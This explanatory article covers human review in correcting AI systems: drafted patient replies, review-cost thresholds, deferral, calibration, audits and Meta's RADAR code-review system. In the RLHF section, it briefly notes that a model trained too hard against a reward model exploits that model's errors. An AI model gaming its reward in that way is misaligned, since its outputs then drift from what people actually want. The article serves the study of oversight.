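# Human review in correcting AI models: workload, engineering cost and trust

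## How AI errors are found and corrected

The correction cycle for an AI system is the repeated sequence of finding an error, judging how serious it is, changing either the faulty output or the system that produced it, testing the change and releasing it. People and software share this work. In human review, a person checks an output or a proposed fix and can reject or change it. In automated feedback, software such as a test, a classifier or another AI model judges an output. Both can be used at any stage of the cycle.

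The law in some places requires a person in this cycle. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Under the working definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The paper also warns that such oversight does not make up for a badly built system. What a person can contribute depends a good deal on the stage at which they come in. The stages are easiest to see by following one error through the whole cycle.

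### A wrong dose in a drafted reply

Many hospitals use language models to draft answers to the messages that patients send through online portals. At Washington University in St. Louis, according to WashU IT (2026), the assistant drafts a response using the patient's message and relevant data from the chart. A clinician must review each draft before it is sent, and can edit or discard it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes how the software sorts each message into a category, such as medications, before drafting a reply. Each category has its own prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with the message. For questions about medicines, the software also pulls the medication list and allergies from the chart.

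Suppose a patient asks how much amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, she should take. Her doctor cut the dose from 10 mg to 5 mg at her last visit because her ankles were swelling. The change is in the visit note, but nobody updated the medication list. The model receives the list but not the note, and it drafts a clear, friendly reply telling her to take 10 mg once a day.

This case is invented, but similar errors occur. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that a model at UNC Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, drafted a message telling a patient that she had received a hepatitis B vaccine. The model had no access to her vaccination records. Vinay Reddy, a family doctor, described the incident to the newspaper.

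The doctor may notice the wrong dose when reading the draft, particularly if the visit was recent, but software may detect it sooner. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated check intended to run before anyone sees a draft. A language model first decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why. If it finds one, it assigns the error a code from a fixed list. The software looks up as many as five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent, to help the model judge the draft. The model's input can also include the last note in the chart, so in the amlodipine case it would at least have the information needed to detect the conflict. If the doctor and the software both miss the wrong dose, the patient or her pharmacist is the next person who could notice it, after the reply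 has been sent.

Someone then has to judge the error. Chen and colleagues list 59 error codes in five domains, which separate mistakes in clinical reasoning from, for example, poor readability or breaches of privacy. A code identifies the type of error but not how much it matters. Twice the intended dose of amlodipine may bring back the swelling or lower the patient's blood pressure too far, whereas doubling the dose of a more dangerous drug could kill the patient. Risk management usually considers both the severity of the possible harm and the probability that it will happen.

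The doctor changes "10" to "5" and sends the reply. For this patient the problem is over.

### Why the model makes the same mistake again

The doctor made an output correction, which fixes or blocks one answer or action and leaves the model as it was. The prompt, the information that the software collects from the chart, and the model's parameters (the numbers it acquired in training) are all unchanged. When another patient with an outdated medication list writes in, the draft is likely to be wrong in the same way. Preventing that takes a model correction, which uses new instructions, filters or training to stop the system from making that kind of error.

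*How UNC Health's Epic InBasket pilot will inform the way AI is* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot in which the software did not learn from users' edits, though people who use these tools can easily assume that it does. Staff incorporated the feedback by rewriting prompts by hand. Clinicians at Washington University can rate drafts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings inform later tuning, but somebody has to act on them before anything changes.

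Quality management has long made the same distinction. FDA's *MDSAP QMS Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure* (2024), written for an international programme that audits medical device makers and unrelated to AI, takes its terms from the ISO 9000 standard. A "correction" removes a detected fault, while a "corrective action" removes its cause so that it does not recur. The procedure lets staff close some cases with a correction alone, such as a detail copied wrongly into a database, because that is often a one-time oversight. A language model's error can seldom be assumed to be a one-time oversight, because the same prompt is used for every message in its category.

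Under the FDA's procedure, staff must establish the cause of an error before they take corrective action, and one method it suggests is to keep asking why. Here, the draft gave 10 mg because the medication list did, and the list mattered so much because the prompt included it but not the visit note. Nobody had updated the list, which is a further cause outside the AI system, and the hospital may do well to fix that too.

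The most direct way to fix the assistant is to give it the missing note. UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, made a similar change during the trial reported in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*. Its team added the assessment and plan from the clinician's last progress note to the prompt. Alternatively, a filter could hold back any draft whose dose differs from the one in the latest note. The remaining options change the model itself.

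Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model learns to predict the next piece of text in good answers and so comes to produce answers like them. For a drafting assistant, the examples would be real patient messages and clinicians' replies to them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) further trains a model that can already follow instructions. People compare two or more answers to the same question and indicate which they prefer, though another AI model can also supply these judgements. A second model learns to predict the preferences. The first model then writes many answers, the second scores them, and training adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

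The scoring model is the reward model. It takes in a question and an answer and gives out a single number, r. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is one half. If the first answer leads by two points, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred score higher. The reward model is therefore an approximation of human preference, and Lambert warns that a model trained too hard against it will exploit its errors.

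Neither kind of training suits the amlodipine error well. An engineer could present the doctor's reply as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one, but the model was never given the note that made 5 mg correct. It might learn from that pair alone to favour lower doses, which would be a new error. Training makes more sense when the model had the right information and used it badly, or when the fault is in tone or emphasis. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

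### Testing and releasing the fix

Adding the visit note to the prompt may fix the dose error but cause others. For instance, longer input could lead to longer replies, or the model might start repeating remarks that the doctor wrote for colleagues. A regression test checks that a change has not broken behaviour that worked before. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* describes a simple regression test for summaries of Irish intensive-care records. After each change to the prompt, the team regenerated all the earlier summaries and looked for any that had got worse. The team also reserved the notes of six patient episodes for the final evaluation.

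The decision to adopt a new prompt can be automated. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, the system tested revised prompts on batches of earlier cases and kept a revision only if eight automated metrics showed enough improvement. The search stopped after three consecutive batches without enough improvement. Other organisations leave the decision to people. In *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, Snider (2026) reports that staff at one hospital refined the prompts for a drafting assistant in July 2024, validated 200 messages in August and held a go/no-go call in September. A sample of 200 messages is large enough to expose common faults but too small to rule out rare ones, because a true wrong-dose rate of about 1.5 per cent could still produce no wrong doses in the sample.

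The hospital's assistant used GPT-4 during validation, but by April 2026, after its launch, it was running on GPT-5.1, several models later. A prompt that works with one model may work less well with its successor, so each upgrade is a reason to rerun the old tests. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) makes a similar point about reviewers, whose training may be out of date once the system's logic has changed.

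Once the new prompt is in use, someone still needs to check whether it worked. In the FDA's procedure, a colleague of the person who made the change verifies its effect before the case closes. For the amlodipine error, the hospital could check whether drafts contradict the latest note less often than they did before the change. Any remaining contradictions start the correction cycle again.

### Where a person can enter the cycle

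The doctor who reads each draft before it goes out is a human "in" the loop. The process waits, and only an approved action runs. Flowable's *human in the loop vs human on the loop* contrasts this with a human "on" the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. An assistant that sent its own replies while a nurse watched a dashboard would be an example. The nurse could stop later messages, but the patient might already have read the wrong dose. Dinstein and Kim point out that people also use "human in the loop" for supervision of a model's training.

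A person can also audit a sample of replies afterwards. The EDPS checklist suggests a fixed rate, for example 10 per cent of the decision logs, covering different kinds of outcome. A random sample of that size is likely to miss rare errors. If two of a month's 2,000 replies contain a wrong dose, a random tenth of the replies has about a one in five chance of including at least one of them. Arize's *What Is Human-On-The-Loop?* therefore recommends weighting the sample towards outputs with low scores or other signs of trouble.

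Clinicians can also write corrections for training, sometimes without intending to. Stanford's record system keeps the patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent, and Chen and colleagues drew nearly 147,000 such sets from about three months of messages. These records show what the clinician changed but not why, so deleting a wrong dose looks much like deleting an unnecessary pleasantry. Replies written in a busy clinic also reflect time pressure. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, therefore tested drafts against both replies that clinicians had sent in ordinary work and replies that they paid experts to write without that pressure.

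Finally, a person can decide whether to approve a fix. That decision affects every later draft, so an hour of review may improve more drafts here than it would if spent on individual messages, but a bad decision can also harm more of them. Approving a fix also requires different knowledge. A doctor can recognise a wrong dose without knowing anything about prompts, but judging whether a new prompt is safe to release takes someone who understands where the tool tends to fail, preferably working with the doctor.

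### What there is to weigh, and how to measure it

Human review requires reviewers' work and engineering, affects speed, and may or may not earn trust. Each of these has its own measures, some of which are misleading on their own.

The simplest measure of reviewers' work is time. Studies of drafted replies record how long clinicians spend reading and answering, and often how much of the draft changed. Seegmiller and colleagues measure the changes sentence by sentence. Suppose a draft has six sentences, the clinician's ideal reply has four, and three match. The clinician would keep three of the draft's six sentences (a precision of 0.5) and would find three of the reply's four already written (a recall of 0.75). The harmonic mean of the two, which the researchers call the edit-F1 score, is 0.6, and it estimates the share of editing work that the draft saves. The score does not measure how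 dangerous an error is, so a four-sentence draft that is perfect except for the dose still scores 0.75. For a whole team, the useful measure is utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up.

Speed can be measured in two ways. The first is how long an output waits for review, or how quickly a supervisor reacts. The second is the time from when somebody reports an error to when the repaired system is in use. The FDA's procedure sets a target of 60 days for corrective actions, and different kinds of fix to an AI model take very different times. A clinic can be fast by the first measure but slow by the second if it corrects each draft in seconds and leaves the prompt unchanged for a year.

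Engineering effort is harder to reduce to one number. Reasonable units include staff hours, computing time and the number of examples that people must prepare or check. The number of examples varies widely. Snider's hospital validated 200 messages before it launched its prompts, while Seegmiller and colleagues used 144,000 conversations to fine-tune their models. Staff must also build and maintain tools such as decision logs and a control that lets reviewers override the system.

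People's trust in a system is distinct from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) measured people's trust in a simulated system separately from their impression of its accuracy. The researchers held the system's true accuracy constant and knew the figure, so they could tell when an impression was wrong.

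Judging trustworthiness requires counting errors, including those that reviewers miss. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer, human or automated, detects. A false alarm is an acceptable output that a reviewer flags as wrong. The EDPS checklist also lists how often reviewers override the system, but a low rate may mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them closely. Planting known errors among the drafts helps to tell the two apart, and the checklist recommends it where it can harm no one. If a hospital puts twenty wrong doses into a test queue and the doctors stop fourteen, their catch rate on those errors is 70 per cent.

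## When a human check is worth its cost

Four quantities decide whether a person should check an output: the chance p that the output is wrong, the loss L if the error gets through, the cost c of one check, and the reviewer's catch rate d. Releasing the output unchecked costs p × L on average. A check costs c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L. The check is therefore worth making when

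c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the review threshold, c / (d × L). An output should go to a person if its estimated chance of error is above this threshold.

Suppose an error costs $2,000 and a check costs $6, for about three minutes of work at $120 an hour. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors saves an average of $1,800 per error, so checking is worth its cost if more than 0.33 per cent of drafts contain an error (6 / 1,800). Catch rates differ widely between tasks. At a catch rate of 15 per cent, the saving falls to $300 per error and the threshold rises to 2 per cent. If 1 per cent of a hospital's drafts contain a serious error, checking them is worthwhile only at the higher catch rate. By this rule, a hospital whose reviewers miss most errors should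 find a better way of checking before it orders more checks.

Some outputs can also deserve a check even when the average error rate is low. Suppose that nine-tenths of the drafts have a 0.1 per cent chance of error and the remaining tenth have a 9.1 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but even the weaker reviewer should now read the risky tenth, because each of those checks prevents about $27 of loss. Organisations therefore want a risk score, which is a model's estimate of p for each output. L also varies between outputs. If a double dose of a drug could kill the patient, the loss is so large that almost any draft about that drug merits a check.

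### Delay, false alarms and reviewers' own mistakes

A check may also hold up the output and cause false alarms. Let w be the cost of the delay, f the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags, and F the cost of each false alarm, such as the time spent rewriting a good reply. The rule becomes

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × F

If the delay costs $2 and the reviewer flags 5 per cent of acceptable outputs, at a cost of $40 each, the right-hand side comes to about $10. The threshold rises to 0.55 per cent for the better reviewer and 3.3 per cent for the weaker one.

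The cost of delay depends on the queue, because each new item can make others wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the best policy is to compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of review plus the cost of this added congestion. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right. In one version, reviewers finish at most one item per period. If they finish one in half of all periods and each waiting item costs 10 cents per period, adding an item to an empty queue costs 20 cents and adding one behind 49 others costs $10, even if nothing else arrives. With the dollar figures above, the threshold for review would then rise from 0.31 per cent to 0.8 per cent as the queue grew, so a threshold set for an empty queue would send too many items to review when the queue is long.

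Reviewers can also turn a correct output into a wrong one, especially if they redo the work instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger model, but the arithmetic also applies to people. If the second worker is right with probability q, whatever the first would have answered, handing over a nearly finished task is worthwhile when p exceeds (1 − q) + c/L, where p is the probability that the first worker is wrong, c is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from a wrong answer. With q at 99 per cent and c/L at 0.3 per cent, the threshold is 1.3 per cent. Most of that comes from the second worker's errors, so making the check cheaper would hardly change it.

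### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read characters, some of them badly printed. Chow assigned a weight to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. A later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rule for rejecting a character and described how errors fall as rejections rise.

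*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. An error carries a penalty of 1, and a rejection carries a fraction of that, say 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. The answer is yes whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

If the reviewer is always right, a check costs $6 and an error costs $2,000, the rejection cost is 6/2,000, or 0.003. The machine should therefore answer alone only when it is at least 99.7 per cent sure. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) expresses the same trade-off with a penalty of 1 for an abstention and K for an error, which would make K about 333 here.

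Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a case. One is ambiguity, which can arise because the input lacks the information needed to settle the answer. The other is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The amlodipine draft is an example of ambiguity, because more training messages would not have supplied the missing visit note.

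Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, but reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose two outputs each have a 2 per cent chance of error, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors of the first kind and 15 per cent of the second. On average, a check prevents $36 of loss on the first output but $6 on the second, which only covers the cost of the check. A rule based only on p, the probability of error, would treat both outputs the same.

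In learning to defer, a model learns from examples when to hand a case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) is an early paper on the approach. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the loss that training tries to reduce as the machine's loss when the machine answers and the person's loss when it defers. Training therefore needs people's answers as well as the correct ones. In content moderation, according to the paper, people will probably do better on satire and on toxic language whose meaning depends on context. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a way to train one model both to predict and to defer, adapting it to a particular expert so that the two together do better than either alone.

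The extra data can be expensive, because if any of four specialists might receive a case, standard training needs all four to answer every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks at most one expert about each example, and is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about it. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries. A hospital would still need some answers from its own staff, and perhaps new ones when the staff changed.

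### Why the risk score must be calibrated

All these rules depend on an estimate of p. A risk score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of errors, so that about 1 per cent of outputs with a score of 1 per cent are wrong. An uncalibrated score misdirects reviewers' work even if the threshold is correct.

If 10,000 outputs have a score of 0.1 per cent but a true error rate of 1 per cent, nobody checks them at a threshold of 0.33 per cent. Reviewing them all would have cost $60,000 and prevented 90 errors worth $180,000, so the organisation loses $120,000 by trusting the score. The opposite mistake wastes reviewers' time. If the score is 1 per cent and the true rate is 0.1 per cent, reviewing the outputs still costs $60,000 but prevents nine errors worth $18,000.

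A score can be badly calibrated and still rank outputs perfectly. If it overstates every risk tenfold, the riskiest output still comes first. This doesn't affect a team that always reviews the top 5 per cent, but it misleads a team that compares the score with a dollar threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

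Language models offer several signs of uncertainty, none of which is a calibrated probability by itself. One is whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Saketos and colleagues note that such agreement often goes with correctness but does not guarantee it. The model that drafted the amlodipine reply might have given 10 mg every time, because nothing in its input contradicted the medication list. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra cost of poor handovers that depends on how badly calibrated the estimates are, and identifies confident wrong answers as the main way such systems fail.

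The usual way to correct the scores is to compare them with known outcomes. Staff label a sample of outputs as right or wrong, and software fits a curve that converts each raw score into the error rate observed at that score. The curve's accuracy depends on the sample, and it can go out of date when the model or the kind of work changes.

### A cost function for content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these signals to choose which moderation decisions should go to a person. A language model looks at a post and returns 0 if the post does not break the policy, 1 if it does, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy does not clearly cover the case.

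The system then collects three kinds of signal:

- the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, including how far the first was ahead of the second
- the confidence that the model reported on a scale from 0 to 100
- whether the model chose one of the two "inconclusive" codes.

A linear model, trained on labelled examples and then calibrated, turns these signals into a probability that the answer is right. If the probability is below a cutoff, a person checks the answer. The researchers tried having the language model reason step by step before answering, but this made the model more confident and its calibration worse, so they left it out of the reported results.

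The researchers based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of a missed error on the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64 per cent as much as a missed error. If reviewers correct every error they receive, as the researchers assume, a person should check an answer only when it has at least a 64 per cent chance of being wrong. This threshold is much higher than 0.33 per cent because a missed error here costs only about one and a half times as much as a review.

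The cost function as printed does not produce that threshold. With c_mis for the cost of a missed error and c_rev for the cost of a review, it is

C = c_mis × (errors missed) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (errors caught) + c_rev × (correct answers escalated)

The function adds c_mis to the cost for every missed error and subtracts c_mis for every caught one. Either term alone would account for the benefit of catching an error. Using both counts that benefit twice, which lowers the break-even chance of error from 64 to 32 per cent. The researchers describe the cost as relative to always trusting the model. That policy should therefore cost nothing, but their results put it at $127.

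The double counting greatly changes the results. In one test, gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, made about 900 decisions on English texts and got 150 wrong. The number of errors caught follows from the published accuracy scores. The last column below recalculates the cost at the stated ratio of 0.64, counting each missed error and each review once.

| Method | Sent to a person | Errors caught | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
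|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 | $132 | $207 |
| Combined signals | 148 | 105 | $38 | $118 |

The combined signals still work much better than the best single one, the comparison the researchers emphasise. But the saving over having no review falls from 70 per cent to about 7 per cent. The reported totals fit a cost ratio nearer 0.7, at which even that saving disappears. The team chose its cutoff to minimise the doubled function, so a cutoff chosen for the plain cost would probably send fewer answers to people and might save more. The possible saving is limited, however, because sending exactly the 150 wrong answers for review would still cost $81.

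In a second test, on short videos in 12 languages, combining the signals lowered the reported cost for gpt-4o-mini to $22, from $37 with the best single signal. Two open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 11B, showed no improvement.

The "inconclusive" codes may be useful regardless of the cost calculation. An unclear post can go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear policy needs a rewrite, which could prevent the same error in later posts.

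### Why the riskiest output may not come first

A risk threshold is enough if reviewers have time to check every output above it. When they don't, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, they may do more good by checking outputs other than the riskiest. For example, a very suspicious answer may be hard to fix because it overstates the scope of its evidence, while a moderately suspicious one may contain a wrong number that the reviewer can correct from the cited table.

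They therefore rank answers by risk × repairability × severity / cost of review. This has the same form as p × d × L / c, the loss prevented per dollar of review, except that repairability replaces the catch rate, d.

The test set contained 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design. Reviewers could check 20 per cent, or 144 answers, so at least 60 per cent of the 360 wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5 per cent of them unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0 per cent, but 88.1 per cent remained unrepaired under the risk ranking, compared with 71.6 per cent under the review-value ranking. The risk ranking therefore sent reviewers about 43 errors that could be repaired, and the review-value ranking sent them about 102.

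How much this matters depends on whether reviewers can block an answer they cannot repair. The test gave no credit for doing so. A doctor can discard a bad draft and write a new reply, and a reviewer with that power would stop nearly the same number of wrong answers under either ranking. The review-value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Weighted by severity, the unreviewed share of errors rose from 54.9 to 66.8 per cent.

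No people took part in the main test. The researchers inserted the errors, used fixed rules to decide which were repairable, and set the repairability ratings by hand, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for an overstated scope. When they raised the two ratings behind repairability by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, with 88.8 per cent unrepaired against 88.1. The advantage usually remained after smaller random changes. The formula gives a good reason to consider more than risk, but how much it would help in a real review queue is unknown.

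Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that the posts nearest the borderline are not always the ones most worth reviewing. Platforms commonly remove posts with a high harm score, keep those with a low one and send the middle to people. Suppose half the posts of one type do $1 of harm and the other half do $1 of good. This type is exactly on the borderline, but an automatic decision loses only 50 cents per post on average. In another type, 90 per cent of posts do $10 of good and 10 per cent do $50 of harm. These posts are worth keeping on average, so they look less doubtful, yet keeping them all causes an average of $5 of harm per post. Review can therefore save ten times as much on the second type.

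### Errors among the outputs that nobody checks

Estimates of p usually come from past reviews. If people check only the outputs that the system escalates, they learn nothing directly about the rest. Saketos and colleagues describe how this selective feedback can perpetuate a mistake. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, the system may classify such answers as safe and stop escalating them. It then receives no labels that could correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until it has enough reviews. Complaints may reveal errors in the unreviewed outputs, but only those that somebody notices and reports.

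A random audit gives more reliable information. Suppose a system sends 1,000 outputs to reviewers, who find 60 errors, and releases another 10,000 without review. Staff then check a random 2 per cent of the released outputs and find three errors among the 200. Each checked output represents 50 released ones, so an estimated 150 of the released outputs contain errors. The system therefore missed an estimated 150 of 210 errors, or 71 per cent, whereas adding up the errors found without weighting them would give 3 of 63, or 5 per cent.

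The audit found only three errors, so the true number among the released outputs could plausibly be from about 30 to 440. But the estimated error rate of 1.5 per cent is well above the 0.33 per cent threshold, and the low end of the range is close to it. The 200 checks cost $1,200. If the estimate is right, reviewing the next 10,000 such outputs would cost $60,000 and prevent errors costing $270,000. Showing that a group is safe to leave unchecked takes a larger sample. At a true error rate of 0.33 per cent, there is still a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors in 900 outputs. Auditors also miss some errors, which makes the released outputs look safer than they are.

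Staff can audit doubtful outputs more often than others, as Arize recommends, as long as every released output has some chance of selection and the system records that chance. An audited output that had a 10 per cent chance of selection then counts as 10 outputs, and one that had a 1 per cent chance counts as 100.

Pinterest uses this method in production. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that handles content that simpler software cannot confidently classify. It passes some items automatically and sends the rest to reviewers. Compared with the previous system, the share passed automatically rose from 20 to 42 per cent, while the estimated share of low-quality items that it missed fell slightly, to 13 per cent. The team needed the audit weights to estimate the share missed.

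To test the effect of ignoring the problem in retraining, the same team retrained one version of the model offline on a representative random sample and another on cases the model had got wrong. With half of all items passing automatically, the first version missed 16 per cent of the low-quality items and the second missed 72 per cent. Passing half the items at random would have missed only about 50 per cent. The known errors came mostly from items the old model had escalated, so they were not representative of all items.

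Audits need not delay answers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that uses cheap automated verifiers to accept or reject answers and a costly, reliable one for doubtful cases. It also sends a small random share of its confident decisions to the reliable verifier, without changing those decisions. It uses the results to adjust its thresholds, improve the scores behind its decisions and learn which cheap verifiers to rely on. Such an audit can protect later users, though it doesn't help the user who received a wrong answer.

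Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because a fixed share cannot adapt when the number of posts surges. Their algorithm requests a label when the system is still too unsure how to treat a type of post, and allows only one such request in the queue at a time. This uses scarce reviewers better, but a random sample is still the simpler way to estimate how many errors the system misses overall.

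Audit results also become outdated. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies payment fraud, where the truth about a transaction may emerge only after a dispute or an investigation. Deng proves that past audits alone cannot establish the current error rate, because the same records are consistent with every current automatic decision being right or every one being wrong. An organisation therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change. Deng's method multiplies that limit by the average age of the audits and adds the result to a cautious estimate of the past error rate. For example, if the audits support an upper estimate of 0.2 per cent, are 20 days old on average, and the error rate might rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the adjusted estimate is 0.4 per cent. If the highest acceptable error rate were 0.33 per cent, those cases would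 go back to human review.

Deng tested the method on historical data with simulated audits, assuming that error rates did not change. On one set of card transactions, the system could decide 84 per cent of cases automatically, but people still had to examine 24 per cent of all cases because they also audited some of the automatic decisions. When they audited too few cases, it took longer to gather enough evidence to automate, while auditing too many eventually increased the total work.

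## Sorting outputs by risk in practice

Meta sorts changes to its software by risk and accepts some of them without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Engineers at Meta normally review one another's changes before adding them to the shared code, but AI tools now help produce changes faster than people can review them. Over one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, and the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

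### How a code change gets through RADAR

RADAR first checks where a change came from. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers approve it once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without an AI review of each one. If a language model writes the edits, they can vary, so each change has to pass the later stages.

Other changes come from RACER, an AI agent that does well-defined jobs such as deleting unused code. RACER works from runbooks, each a prewritten prompt for one type of job. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in software that is in use) during the past 60 days. Engineers must also have rarely reversed or rejected its changes, and it must have made enough changes to judge. RADAR limits each runbook to a set number of changes per day, at most 2,000, and permanently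 blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

If a person wrote the change, they must have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rota. RADAR excludes open-source code, certain sensitive files and code covered by SOX, a US law on companies' financial reporting.

The next stage is a risk score. A machine-learning model predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. In an example that Adams and colleagues give, flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. How safe a change must be depends on its source:

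| Source of the change | Risk score needed | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI-written changes | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

Groups within Meta can set their own thresholds. One group has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the score effectively excludes nothing, and the group relies on the AI review instead.

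A percentile cutoff limits how much work can skip human review, but not how risky that work is. If all of Meta's code became twice as likely to cause incidents and the company recalculated the percentiles, the safest half could still skip review.

In the AI review, a language model checks the code for signs of safety, such as reformatting or added tests, and signs of risk, such as logic errors or security weaknesses. It accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, it sends the change to a person.

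RADAR also uses deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and always give the same result for the same input. For example, a change written by a person must have acceptable results from automated builds and tests. A bot's change that passes everything waits for a set period, during which an engineer can still reject it. A person's change can go in immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it passes a stricter set of checks, it needs no human review. Changes that fail any stage go to ordinary human review.

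### Fewer incidents among safer changes

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them, or 62 per cent, to the shared code. The changes that RADAR reviewed were reversed by engineers at one third of the rate for other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. There were too many changes for chance to explain these differences, but they could arise because RADAR handles changes that were less likely to cause trouble in the first place. The comparison therefore does not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do.

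Sorting alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. In the example above, the riskiest 10 per cent of changes include 60 per cent of those that cause incidents, so their incident rate is six times the average. The other 90 per cent include the remaining 40 per cent, so their rate is 0.44 times the average. The safer group's rate would therefore be about one thirteenth of the riskier group's even if the same people reviewed both groups in the same way. Most of RADAR's thresholds are stricter than the one in this example, and RADAR also excludes runbooks with recent incidents, so selection could account for much of the fiftyfold difference.

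The published rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38 per cent that it did not land. People may have reviewed and landed some of those, but authors may have abandoned others, which could not then cause incidents. If all the reversals came from changes that RADAR landed, the reversal rate for those changes would be about 1.6 times the published rate. That would be a little over half the rate for other changes, if the comparison rate counts only landed changes.

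Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal, and add that experts examined every incident and that none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Ordinary review would therefore probably have missed them too, which would be better evidence for RADAR than the ratios are. Meta could test this properly by choosing at random which eligible changes people review and which land automatically. It could also audit a random sample of the changes RADAR approves.

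The evidence on loosening the threshold is weaker. Meta raised the threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent, after which RADAR approved 60.31 per cent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they do not give the earlier approval rate, and their reversal and incident rates combine the periods before and after the change, so incidents could have risen afterwards without this being visible in the combined figures.

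They also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", compared with changes that people reviewed. This cannot be literally true, because a reduction of 100 per cent would bring the time to zero. If human-reviewed changes took 330 per cent longer, the reduction was about 77 per cent, and if they took 3.3 times as long, it was about 70 per cent. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 per cent. Simple changes probably close faster whoever reviews them, so selection affects the figures for speed as well.

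### A randomised trial in breast screening

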